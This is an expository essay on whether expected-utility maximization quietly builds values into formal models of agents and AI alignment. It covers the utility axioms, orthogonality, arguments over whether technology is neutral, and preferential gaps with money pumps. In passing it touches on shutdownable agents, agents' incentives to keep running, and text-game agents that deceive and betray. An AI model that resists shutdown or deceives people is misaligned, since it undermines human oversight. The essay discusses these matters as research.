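# Is Maximization a Hidden Value Commitment in Formal Models of Agency?

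## Expected-utility maximization and the claim that it is neutral

Expected utility theory, used by economists, philosophers and computer scientists, is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent (a person, a firm, a machine or anything else that chooses) gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then averages these numbers for each available action, weighting them by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to one's ends, and lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

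A maximizer is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximizers, and that many have therefore treated alignment as the problem of aligning a maximizer. The maximizing frame is this practice of modelling rational or advanced agents as maximizers by default.

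People who use expected-utility maximization usually consider it neutral about what an agent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) disputes this. It reports that 87% of the alignment papers it sampled use utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, and argues that anyone who adopts the framework also adopts value-laden assumptions. Judging between the two positions requires knowing fairly exactly what the model assumes.

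### Options, outcomes and utilities

An option is something the agent can choose, and an outcome is a way things may turn out that matters to the agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Her options are to take the umbrella or to leave it behind. The possible outcomes are that she ends up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet.

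To prefer one thing to another, on the reading most philosophers favour, is to judge it more desirable. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Suppose the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

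EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She takes it.

If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker ranks the three outcomes exactly as before. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it at home. Her choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, which raises the question of where the gaps come from.

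### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They began with preferences, and derived the utilities from them. The preferences in question range over lotteries, which are options that yield each outcome with a known probability. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.) Four axioms govern these preferences:

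- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third option.

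Each axiom has its critics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the agent's choices.

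The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the construction with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. By Continuity, the traveller likes some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The same method gives a utility to any other destination ranked between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Independence then allows one to replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent chance of Cardiff, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of Cardiff. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

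Two features of this result matter for neutrality. The traveller need not think in numbers, since the theorist derives them from her preferences. The axioms also do not refer to holidays or anything else an agent might care about.

### One rule, different values

Suppose an agent can either take 50 units of money for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 units or nothing. If its utility function is u(x) = x, the sure sum has a utility of 50 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent is indifferent. If the function is u(x) = √x, the sure sum has a utility of about 7.07 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the sure sum. It would take any sure sum above 25 units, because √25 = 5. If the function is u(x) = x², the agent tosses the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of 5,000 and the sure sum has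 a utility of 2,500.

All three agents follow the same rule and differ only in u. Daniel Bernoulli drew a similar contrast in 1738. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper may not. Each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Both men can be maximizing expected utility, and the theory gives no grounds for criticizing either.

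But the shape of the curve can hide differences in why people avoid a gamble. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 5*, describes two siblings who both prefer one pizza to a coin toss for two pizzas or none. One is full after the first pizza, while the other would happily eat more but cannot face the risk of going hungry. The same sort of concave utility curve fits both siblings in this choice. Whether it should is part of the dispute over Independence.

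### The neutrality claim

The strongest form of the claim is that a utility function can encode any final goals (things an agent values for their own sake) and any rates at which the agent would trade one against another, and that the rule for choosing is the same whichever function is used. On this view, the theory constrains how an agent's preferences fit together and how it chooses means to its ends, but places no constraint on the ends themselves.

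Similar statements are common. Thoma writes in *Decision Theory* that the theory is often an account of taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be"; it rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe their content. Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, a reference page for alignment researchers, says that utilities can reflect "any sort of morality or values", and gives selfishness, altruism and paperclips as examples. Economics textbooks add the assumption that the agent is selfish. A maximizer may prefer giving to charity over dining well, or its child's life over its own.

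A person who thinks lying is wrong regardless of the consequences looks like a harder case, since the model ranks acts only by their possible outcomes. The usual reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, is to count the lie as part of the outcome, so that "I get the job" and "I get the job by lying" are different outcomes with their own utilities. How far this approach can be extended, especially to absolute prohibitions, is a separate question.

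The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the most careful version of the neutrality claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he assumes that the agents under study are maximizers and grants that this is "undeniably a substantive assumption". He writes that it is an assumption about what instrumental rationality consists in and not about final goals, because maximizing is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

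This version concedes that real agents might not fit the model. Tarsney is sceptical of the best-known argument that highly optimized agents must fit it, the coherence argument, which says that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose things it values. A maximizer in Tarsney's setup also chooses from a fixed ranking, without regard to its own past choices or to which alternatives are on offer. An agent that cares about such things can fit the model only if they are included in the description of the outcomes. A ranking also places every outcome above, below or level with every other, so neutrality between rankings amounts to neutrality between values only if every reasonable set of values ranks all outcomes in this way.

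Critics of the frame often agree that it separates means from ends, but object to that separation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call expected utility theory a theory of instrumental rather than value rationality, and consider it badly incomplete because it gives no guidance on why or how to value human and animal lives. They add that it does constrain what an agent's preferences can be. The two sides therefore largely agree that the theory doesn't specify which ends are worth having, but disagree about whether that is a virtue and how much the constraints already settle.

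### The orthogonality thesis

The same split underlies the orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about artificial minds. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom gives the standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where intelligence means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so one can picture intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, a highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

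Bostrom notes that a system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also does not extend the thesis to rationality in any richer sense than skill at planning. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, stresses that the claim is about which designs are possible and does not endorse any goal. The claim also does not cover every design. The goals of AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an agent, can only be functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily rework it to have goals about diamonds in the outside world.

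Neutrality and orthogonality are easily confused. In the formalism, a probability function represents what the agent believes and a utility function represents what it wants, and one can change either without changing the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation from the outset, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be right about animals, but it does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds could exist, not how existing ones arose. The objection does support a narrower point, that a theorist's ability to write any utility function next to any probability function is no evidence that an engineer can build the corresponding machine.

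Orthogonality also does not imply neutrality. Suppose some goals leave certain options unranked, so that no utility function captures them faithfully. A machine with such goals might still be arbitrarily intelligent. Orthogonality would still hold, but the neutrality claim would be doubtful.

### Five meanings of "maximize"

Some of the disagreement about neutrality comes from the word "maximize", which people use in at least five ways.

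The theorem supports only a description of a pattern of preferences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she were maximizing the expectation of some function, whatever goes on inside her. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) describes a long-running contrast between a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, and a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. The theorem is compatible with both readings. A commenter on the Arbital page warns that people easily slide from "can be viewed as" a maximizer to "is" one, and suspects that most of the force of calling something a maximizer comes from assumptions that the theorems do not establish.

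Maximizing can also be a step-by-step procedure that an agent follows. Thoma imagines deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, with an even chance that the boat is seaworthy. She assigns a utility of 200 to the year if the boat is seaworthy, 20 if it isn't, and 100 to staying at home. She calculates that living on the boat has an expected utility of 110, and decides to go. Few agents reason like this, and someone who is bad at such calculations may do better with a rule of thumb.

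As a norm, "maximize expected utility" is a standard for judging whether a choice was rational, however the agent arrived at it. Its content depends on what utilities are. If they measure strength of desire, the norm is to do what one expects to satisfy one's desires best. If they only record preferences, Thoma points out, the instruction becomes empty, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already complies by acting on its preferences, and an agent that violates them has no utility function to maximize. The norm then amounts to advice to satisfy the axioms.

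Engineers, by contrast, mean the training objective, which is the measure they train a system to score higher on. Tarsney distinguishes an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards from one trained to maximize it, since a trained system need not pursue the score used to train it. The score may also have little to do with preferences about the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that frontier AI systems are now trained primarily to predict the next token, a small piece of text, although reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, still plays an important role.

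The 87% figure should be read with this in mind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* introduces utility maximization as a view of human behaviour, then explains the high count by noting that maximization is inherent in reward modelling and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A theory of human behaviour and a method of training machines could each carry values, but not necessarily the same values or in the same way.

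Finally, in everyday speech, to maximize is to get as much as possible of some quantity, such as money or paperclips. The axioms don't require an agent to do this. Suppose the agent in the coin example has the capped utility function u(x) = min(x, 50), which rises with each unit up to 50 and then stays flat. The sure 50 units have a utility of 50. The coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, since the second 50 units add nothing. The agent is indifferent between a certain 50 units and a certain million. Yet it satisfies all four axioms, because any agent that ranks lotteries by the expectation of some function does. Utility functions can also be bounded in time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that one can often view present-day AI tools, insofar as they are maximizers at all, as having such functions, which give them no incentive to keep running beyond a set limit.

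Capping the quantity does not cap the agent's effort. The agent with the capped function values a 99% chance of 50 units at 49.5 and a 99.9% chance at 49.95, so it prefers the second. It gains nothing from a fifty-first unit, but it has some reason to keep raising the probability of getting the first fifty until it is certain of them.

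## What it means for a tool or a model to carry values

Calling the maximizing frame value-laden implies that a piece of mathematics can carry values, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. Philosophers of technology have long argued over the same question about physical tools. Their debate centres on the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool has no values in itself and only its uses can be good or bad. On this view, a hammer can be used to build a house or crush a skull, but the hammer itself is neither good nor bad.

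The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the best-known defence of the thesis in 2014. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reads Pitt as claiming that artifacts cannot embody values, which is stronger than claiming that they usually don't. A single counterexample would refute the strong claim, but it would leave open whether any other artifact carries values. Refuting Pitt would therefore do little for critics of expected utility theory, who would still have to show that this particular theory carries values.

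### Looking for values in a bridge

Pitt argues that artifacts don't contain values in any significant sense, because nobody can identify those values empirically from the artifacts. He challenges a famous story about Robert Moses, the New York planner said to have built the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses to keep Black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. (Later writers have disputed the story.) Pitt asks where on the blueprint of an overpass one could point to the value. The height is one number among many, and the finished structure is stone and pavement. He also notes that people see different things in the same object. For example, a university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a career to its players. If "carrying values" means only that a designer weighed cost against safety, then every product of a human decision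 carries values, and the claim that artifacts carry them is trivial.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), replies that an object can embody a value even if nobody can detect it. City benches with bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and they work well partly because few passers-by notice what the bars are for. Miller also thinks that investigators can often detect values by asking what reason there could be for a feature. He proposes as a sufficient condition that an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function laden with that value effectively, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast decisions. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled passengers would now mean re-digging much of it, whatever New Yorkers now think about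 access.

Heyndels accepts Miller's conclusion but not his reasons. A value that is hard to notice may still be detectable by someone with the right training. A programmer, for example, could read a social network's code and discover that the network boosts its owner's posts. Pitt could also grant that a danger sign conveys a concern for safety but insist that the concern lies in the message and its readers, not in the metal the sign is made of.

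Heyndels argues that Pitt's mistake is to treat an artifact as only a physical object. A car can malfunction and a hammer can be a bad hammer, and no description of mass and shape captures this. Artifacts also have functions, which researchers routinely discover. Historians examine evidence of what Moses intended, and sociologists can find that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even if no member meant it to. For Heyndels, if an artifact's intended function deserves moral approval or disapproval, and people mostly use the artifact for that function, then it embodies the corresponding value. The account also covers harmful functions that nobody intended, such as those of a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

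This is the stronger reply to Pitt because it explains what one would look for. It also ties the values to people, since Heyndels says they ultimately derive from human intentions or from a culpable lack of awareness.

### Tools that change what people do

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, draws on the philosopher Michael Klenk to explain two problems with the view that a designer's intentions determine an artifact's values. On this view, the values can never change, however people later use the artifact. And if two engineers built physically identical objects for different purposes, it would be unclear whose purpose counted. Heyndels answers the first problem by including the intentions of later users. Klenk replaces intentions with affordances, a term from ecological psychology for the actions that an object makes possible for a given creature. For example, a desk affords writing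 to an adult and shelter to an animal. On Klenk's account, an artifact can embody a value by enabling or encouraging valuable actions.

Tollon adds that affordances differ in strength. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but he argues that the AK-47 invites it more strongly. Defaults can also make one choice more likely. When Britain switched to pension schemes that enrol workers unless they opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%, although they could still choose either way.

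The philosopher David Morrow reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives. John Danaher explains the argument in a 2017 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Morrow counts a technology as neutral if it can have bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. He observes that technologies make some options easier, and that decent people may respond in ways that together cause harm. A fast train that cuts an evening on Broadway from nine hours to five may draw a theatregoer away from her local playhouse. Industrial trawling makes it easy for each fisherman to catch more, until the stock collapses. Danaher doubts that a fisherman who understands this and overfishes anyway is blameless. He adds that technologies can also favour good outcomes, since cheaper monitoring makes a fishing quota easier to enforce.

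Morrow assumes, at least loosely, that people act to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences. A version of the maximizing model is therefore a premise in Morrow's argument that technologies are not neutral. That premise is consistent with the conclusion, so one can hold that tools carry values without holding that the model does.

### From bridges to a mathematical model

Not all of this carries over to expected utility theory. Miller confines his argument to material objects, and the theory has no physical features to inspect. But it is easier to examine than an overpass in one respect. Critics who say it favours certain values can point to an axiom, and anyone can work out which preferences that axiom forbids. Pitt's demand to be shown the values is therefore reasonable for a formal theory.

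The idea of a function applies to the theory as well as to tools, but the theory has several functions. An economist may use it to predict choices, a philosopher to judge them, and an engineer to specify a machine. Heyndels's approach would assign values to each use separately, and could easily assign different values to a forecast of what advanced AI will do and a plan for building it.

Miller's definition of a value suggests that maximization is neutral. He defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A utility function does that, but the instruction to maximize expected utility provides no ranking until someone supplies the function. The instruction does limit what they can supply, though, because the function has to give every outcome a number.

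The arguments about affordances and costs are the easiest to apply to formal models. A formalism makes some goals easy to write down and others awkward, and machines that fit it may behave alike in some ways even if their goals differ. To illustrate his point about longevity, Miller describes government computer systems that still run on code from the 1970s because few people understand them well enough to replace them. An assumption built into textbooks and training methods could persist for similar reasons.

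The charge that the maximizing frame carries values can therefore mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. The tests adapt to the maximizing frame the arguments of the philosophers discussed above, who do not draw this three-way distinction themselves.

- The exclusion test: does the frame rule out values that a reasonable agent could hold? An overpass that lets cars through and stops buses is the physical counterpart.
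- The tendency test: does building agents to fit the frame make some outcomes likelier, whatever goal the agents have? This extends the reasoning of Klenk, Tollon and Morrow from tools to machines.
- The justification test: does defending the frame require a premise about what matters? The model here is Miller's condition that a feature have no other reasonable justification.

A frame might accommodate every reasonable set of values and still make some kinds of behaviour more common once engineers build machines to fit it.

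The tests also call for different evidence. Proofs can show which preferences an axiom forbids, but not whether a reasonable agent could have them. Transitivity, for example, rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but most people would not count that as suppressing a value. A claim about tendencies needs mathematics or experiments to show that an outcome is more likely under one design than under another.

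The justification test depends on which premises count as claims about what matters. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung uses a standard distinction between epistemic values, such as predictive accuracy and internal coherence, and non-epistemic ones, such as ethical and political values. Defending the frame because it predicts behaviour well would rely only on epistemic values, but defending it because agents ought to avoid certain losses might also require non-epistemic ones.

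Dung argues that empirical alignment research is strongly value-laden. Researchers who call a system aligned or harmless are judging some behaviour desirable, and because errors in the field could directly harm society, they must also decide which errors to risk. But he sets aside formal and conceptual work, so his conclusion doesn't extend to the maximizing frame.

### Values in the goal and values in the rule

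Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use Pitt's own definition of a value to argue against him. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Unlike a bridge, which endorses nothing, an artificial agent has a goal, ranks its options and acts on the ranking. They conclude that such an agent embodies moral values if it contains a model that ranks options by their moral desirability and this model reliably guides its choices.

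The evidence cited comes from 2023 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which agents played text adventures from a benchmark of 134 games, choosing among the actions offered. An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates which action will earn the most reward and takes it, even if that means shooting a rival. A modified version has an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each action for immorality and lowers the action's expected reward accordingly. The agent with the conscience behaved better than the ordinary one in ten categories of wrongdoing and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing.

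If this shows that AI can embody moral values, those values are in the ranking of outcomes. Swoboda and Lauwaert call the agent without a moral model the "value-free version", but it also picks the option with the highest expected reward. Because both agents maximize, comparing them cannot show whether maximizing carries a value of its own. By Miller's definition, the "value-free" agent also has a value, though not a moral one, because its reward ranks some outcomes above others.

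Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) come closer to the maximizing frame in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, since their subject is mathematical optimization. They argue that values can enter through all three parts of an optimization problem: the objective to maximize or minimize, the decision variables that the decision-maker controls, and the constraints that fix which choices are allowed.

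Writing down an objective means deciding which goals count and how to weigh them. A shirt company that minimizes only the cost of its textiles may end up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous. Choosing the decision variable means assuming who is in control. Treating a regulatory fine as a single dollar figure, for example, leaves out the deliberation that produces fines. A subtler problem is that a constraint doesn't rank the options that satisfy it. A city could let private firms run its transport for profit, on condition that they provide some service to poor neighbourhoods, or it could have a public agency provide as much access as its budget allows. Both arrangements take account of access and cost, but the firms have no reason to provide more than the minimum service.

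A defender of neutrality can accept nearly all of this and reply that the values come from the people who fill in the template, and that other people could fill it in differently. Laufer and colleagues also explicitly exclude models that use optimization to describe how agents behave, as in game theory and biology. They say such models may reveal their makers' values but do not serve to justify a particular "optimized" decision.

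That puts much of the maximizing frame outside their scope, including every prediction that advanced AI systems will act like maximizers. The exclusion arguably doesn't cover an engineer who builds a machine to maximize an objective on the ground that rational agents do this, because the engineer is using the description to help justify a design.

### Do the methods favour some moral theories?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers could solve the technical problem of alignment first and load whatever values they liked afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness, has much the same structure, so Gabriel expects it to be among the easier moral theories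 to build in.

Rights are harder to build in, because a right can forbid an act no matter how much good the act would do. Programmers can add constraints to the optimization, but they have to specify them fully in advance, and agents tend to respect them only approximately. Kantian and contractualist theories are harder still, since they require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it. Gabriel thought this was well beyond most artificial agents of the time.

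Part of the difficulty has since eased. Pan and colleagues also tested language models, and prompted some of them in plain words to follow deontological rules against lying, stealing or harming others. The prompted agent behaved better than the unprompted one in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. The benchmark counts white lies as deception. Engineers can now state a prohibition without turning it into a reward, but they still can't be sure that the agent will comply, and Gabriel thought that guarantee was hard to get.

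Gabriel tentatively concludes that the methods for building agents may influence which values people can encode. This claim is about which values are easier to build in, so it bears more on the tendency test than on the exclusion test. It also concerns a training method, and a trained agent does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that a reinforcement learner is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, with reward in place of pleasure. She also argues that researchers, through their language, silently commit to a moral framework they might reject if pressed. They use "utility function" and "value function" as technical terms, then speak of "beneficial" or "value-aligned" AI, and the mathematical sense of utility starts to stand in for the moral one.

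Roff concludes that the "utility" in a utility function and the "utility" in utilitarianism have the same content, rejecting the obvious objection that they are different concepts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities stand for preferences, and she traces that idea to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, and to a view of preferences as desires whose satisfaction contributes to happiness.

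The history does not show this, because a word can come to mean something different from what it originally meant. A man who cares only about his own wealth can have a utility function, but he is not a utilitarian, because he gives no weight to anyone else's happiness. Roff herself observes that a reinforcement learner is not inherently social. But her warning about language still holds, since people can slide from one sense of a word to another only if the senses differ.

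She also suggests relaxing the assumption of maximization, so that an agent could have "had enough" reward. That might not require abandoning expected utility theory, since a maximizer with a capped utility function gains no utility from reward beyond a set amount.

### What the survey of alignment papers measured

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* is the source of the figure that 87% of alignment papers use utility maximization. The researchers started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of them, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about it, including whether it uses utility maximization as an approach to alignment.

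The annotators agreed on that question 84.2% of the time, but their mean Cohen's kappa was only 0.365. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Chance agreement is high when nearly all the answers are the same. Two people who each answered yes to a random 87% of the papers and no to the rest would agree about 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of the time, so 84.2% is only a modest improvement. A version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided answers is 0.685. The total is probably about right for these papers, but the coding of any single paper is not very reliable.

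The choice of seed papers affects the result more. Researchers who cite work on learning from human feedback tend to use or discuss that method, which has maximization built in. Seeds from the mathematical theory of agency, or from research on the inner workings of neural networks, might have produced quite a different count. The 87% therefore describes one large branch of alignment research, not the whole field.

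The paper mostly asserts that the framework is value-laden. It cites a 2001 book by the anthropologist David Graeber for the claim but gives no derivation. It comes closer to an argument when it says that anyone who aligns models by optimizing preferences must believe, at a minimum, that values are individual, rational, monist (a single value explains the value of everything else), static and abstract, and that they take the form of utility functions to be maximized. In support, it cites work that challenges rational choice theory as an account of real people and cultures, but a theory can describe people badly without favouring some values over others.

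Several of these beliefs do not follow from the axioms. A utility function can depend on what happens to a whole community, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows an agent's preferences to change from one choice to the next. The annotators also struggled to identify such commitments in the papers. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, and 51% on whether it treated values as static or dynamic.

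The survey is better evidence that the field has been inattentive. By its count, 79% of the papers never define or describe values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures fit Roff's worry about words changing meaning unnoticed, but they don't show that the mathematics requires anyone to hold a particular view of value.

Of the beliefs on the list, monism may come closest to following from the axioms. A utility function places every combination of friendship and knowledge on a single scale, and some people think that such goods cannot always be ranked against each other. But the function can give weight to both goods, so it does not imply that only one thing is good in itself.

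## Completeness: must every pair of options be ranked?

The completeness axiom puts friendship and knowledge on a single scale. An agent violates it by having a preferential gap, a pair of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The usual reason for thinking people have such gaps, and may reasonably have them, is the small-improvement argument.

### Two careers and a pay rise

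Suppose a woman can become a tax accountant or a lumberjack. She has thought hard about both careers and prefers neither to the other. An accountancy firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers the better-paid accountancy job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to being a lumberjack.

If she had been indifferent between the careers, u(accountant) would equal u(lumberjack). Since u(accountant with raise) is greater than u(accountant), it would also be greater than u(lumberjack), and she should take the firm's offer. But she still has no preference between the two careers, so no assignment of numbers fits her preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses this to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. An agent that lacks a preference between two options is indifferent if any improvement or worsening of either one, however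 slight, would give it a preference. If some such change would leave it without a preference, it has a gap. Other changes can still give an agent with a gap a preference. Thornley cannot choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't help, but adding raisins to it would make him prefer the pistachio.

Gaps also have a precise mathematical description. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) relies on a theorem of the philosopher Richard Bradley that represents an agent with gaps by a set of functions rather than one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. Suppose accountancy scores 10 for pay and 2 for fresh air, forestry scores 4 and 8, and the woman thinks pay deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. Each weight in that range gives a different function. At 40%, accountancy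 is worth 5.2 and forestry 6.4. At 60%, accountancy is worth 6.8 and forestry 5.6. If the raise lifts accountancy's pay score to 10.5, its value rises at every weight, to 5.4 at 40% and 7.1 at 60%. Forestry is still worth more at 40% and accountancy at 60%, so she still prefers neither career to the other.

Perhaps one career is better and the woman doesn't know which, but that ignorance alone wouldn't justify a gap in her ranking. A maximizer that is unsure how good each career would be can average over the possibilities, and £500 would break any exact tie between the averages. A defender of gaps therefore needs a case in which the chooser knows everything relevant. The philosopher Ruth Chang offers two in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). In the first, a god who could see every detail of a life in tax and a life in the forest might still judge that neither was better,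 even after a small improvement to one of them. In the second, a person drinking jasmine tea and rooibos is the authority on which tastes better to her now, yet she may find that neither does, and that this would still be true if the jasmine were slightly nicer.

Another suggestion is that "better" is merely vague, as "bus" is when applied to an odd-looking vehicle. Chang replies that we may settle a vague case by arbitrarily adopting a sharper definition, but that nobody should decide whether to take a child into foster care by tossing a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests. This reply is persuasive about foster care but less so about tea, where tossing a coin seems acceptable.

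### Parity and the hiring committee

Chang's own explanation is that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Things on a par are comparable, but they differ greatly in kind and each is better in some respect. Their overall value falls in the same range, as when two very different essays both deserve a B. Completeness is an axiom about preferences rather than values, but someone whose preferences follow her values will violate it when she finds two options on a par, because she will neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

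Chang infers from this that current AI design misrepresents human values, because it allows only three verdicts on a pair of options, which are to take the first, take the second, or toss a coin. She proposes that machines flag hard cases and pass them to people. In her example, a hiring program finds that Arun is more productive, that Bing is more creative and a better colleague, and that neither is the better hire overall. The hiring committee may then commit the firm to productivity, in which case the program raises the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and applies the new weight to later applicants. If the committee picks Arun without making that commitment, the program continues to treat the pair as a hard case.

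Chang insists that the commitment must actually take place. A program that predicted it perfectly and adjusted the weights in advance would get the committee's values wrong, because on her view the act of committing creates a new reason. That claim about value is contentious, but the design doesn't depend on it. Chang thinks that mathematics with room for a fourth relation could help align machines even if hard cases turn out to be cases of ignorance or vagueness.

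### Trading in a circle

The main argument against gaps is that an agent with them can lose out. The woman prefers the accountancy job with the raise (A+) to the same job without it (A), and has a gap between each of these and the lumberjack's job (B).

1. She holds A+, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept.
2. She now holds B, and someone offers her A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again.
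3. She now holds A, and has given up the raise for nothing.

This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it with something it likes less than what it started with. But the woman's preferences don't require her to make either trade, and she loses nothing if she refuses one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore constructs a pump that is supposed to be unavoidable for the agent.

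In a version with dollars, an agent holds A and knows that it will receive up to four offers in a fixed order: A less $1, A less $2, B, and B less $1. The offers stop once it accepts one. The agent has a gap between A and B, meaning that it prefers neither, and taking a dollar or two off either doesn't change that. It reasons backwards from the last offer.

- At the fourth offer, it can take B less $1 or keep A. It has a gap between them, so it might do either.
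- At the third, refusing B could leave it with B less $1, which is worse, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. It therefore takes B.
- At the second, it can take A less $2 or wait for B. It might do either.
- At the first, refusing A less $1 could leave it with A less $2, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A less $1. It therefore accepts.

The agent has paid a dollar, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

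The argument relies mainly on two of its many premises. The first is a principle of caution, that an agent should not take a course that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. Gustafsson acknowledges a worry that this is less plausible for an agent that is sure it would not go on to make the bad choice, but he thinks he can answer it. The second premise, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a rational choice depends only on what is still available, not on how the agent reached the decision.

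Gustafsson's conclusion requires only that an agent have a procedure that would rank any two options if the agent compared them. The agent doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum.

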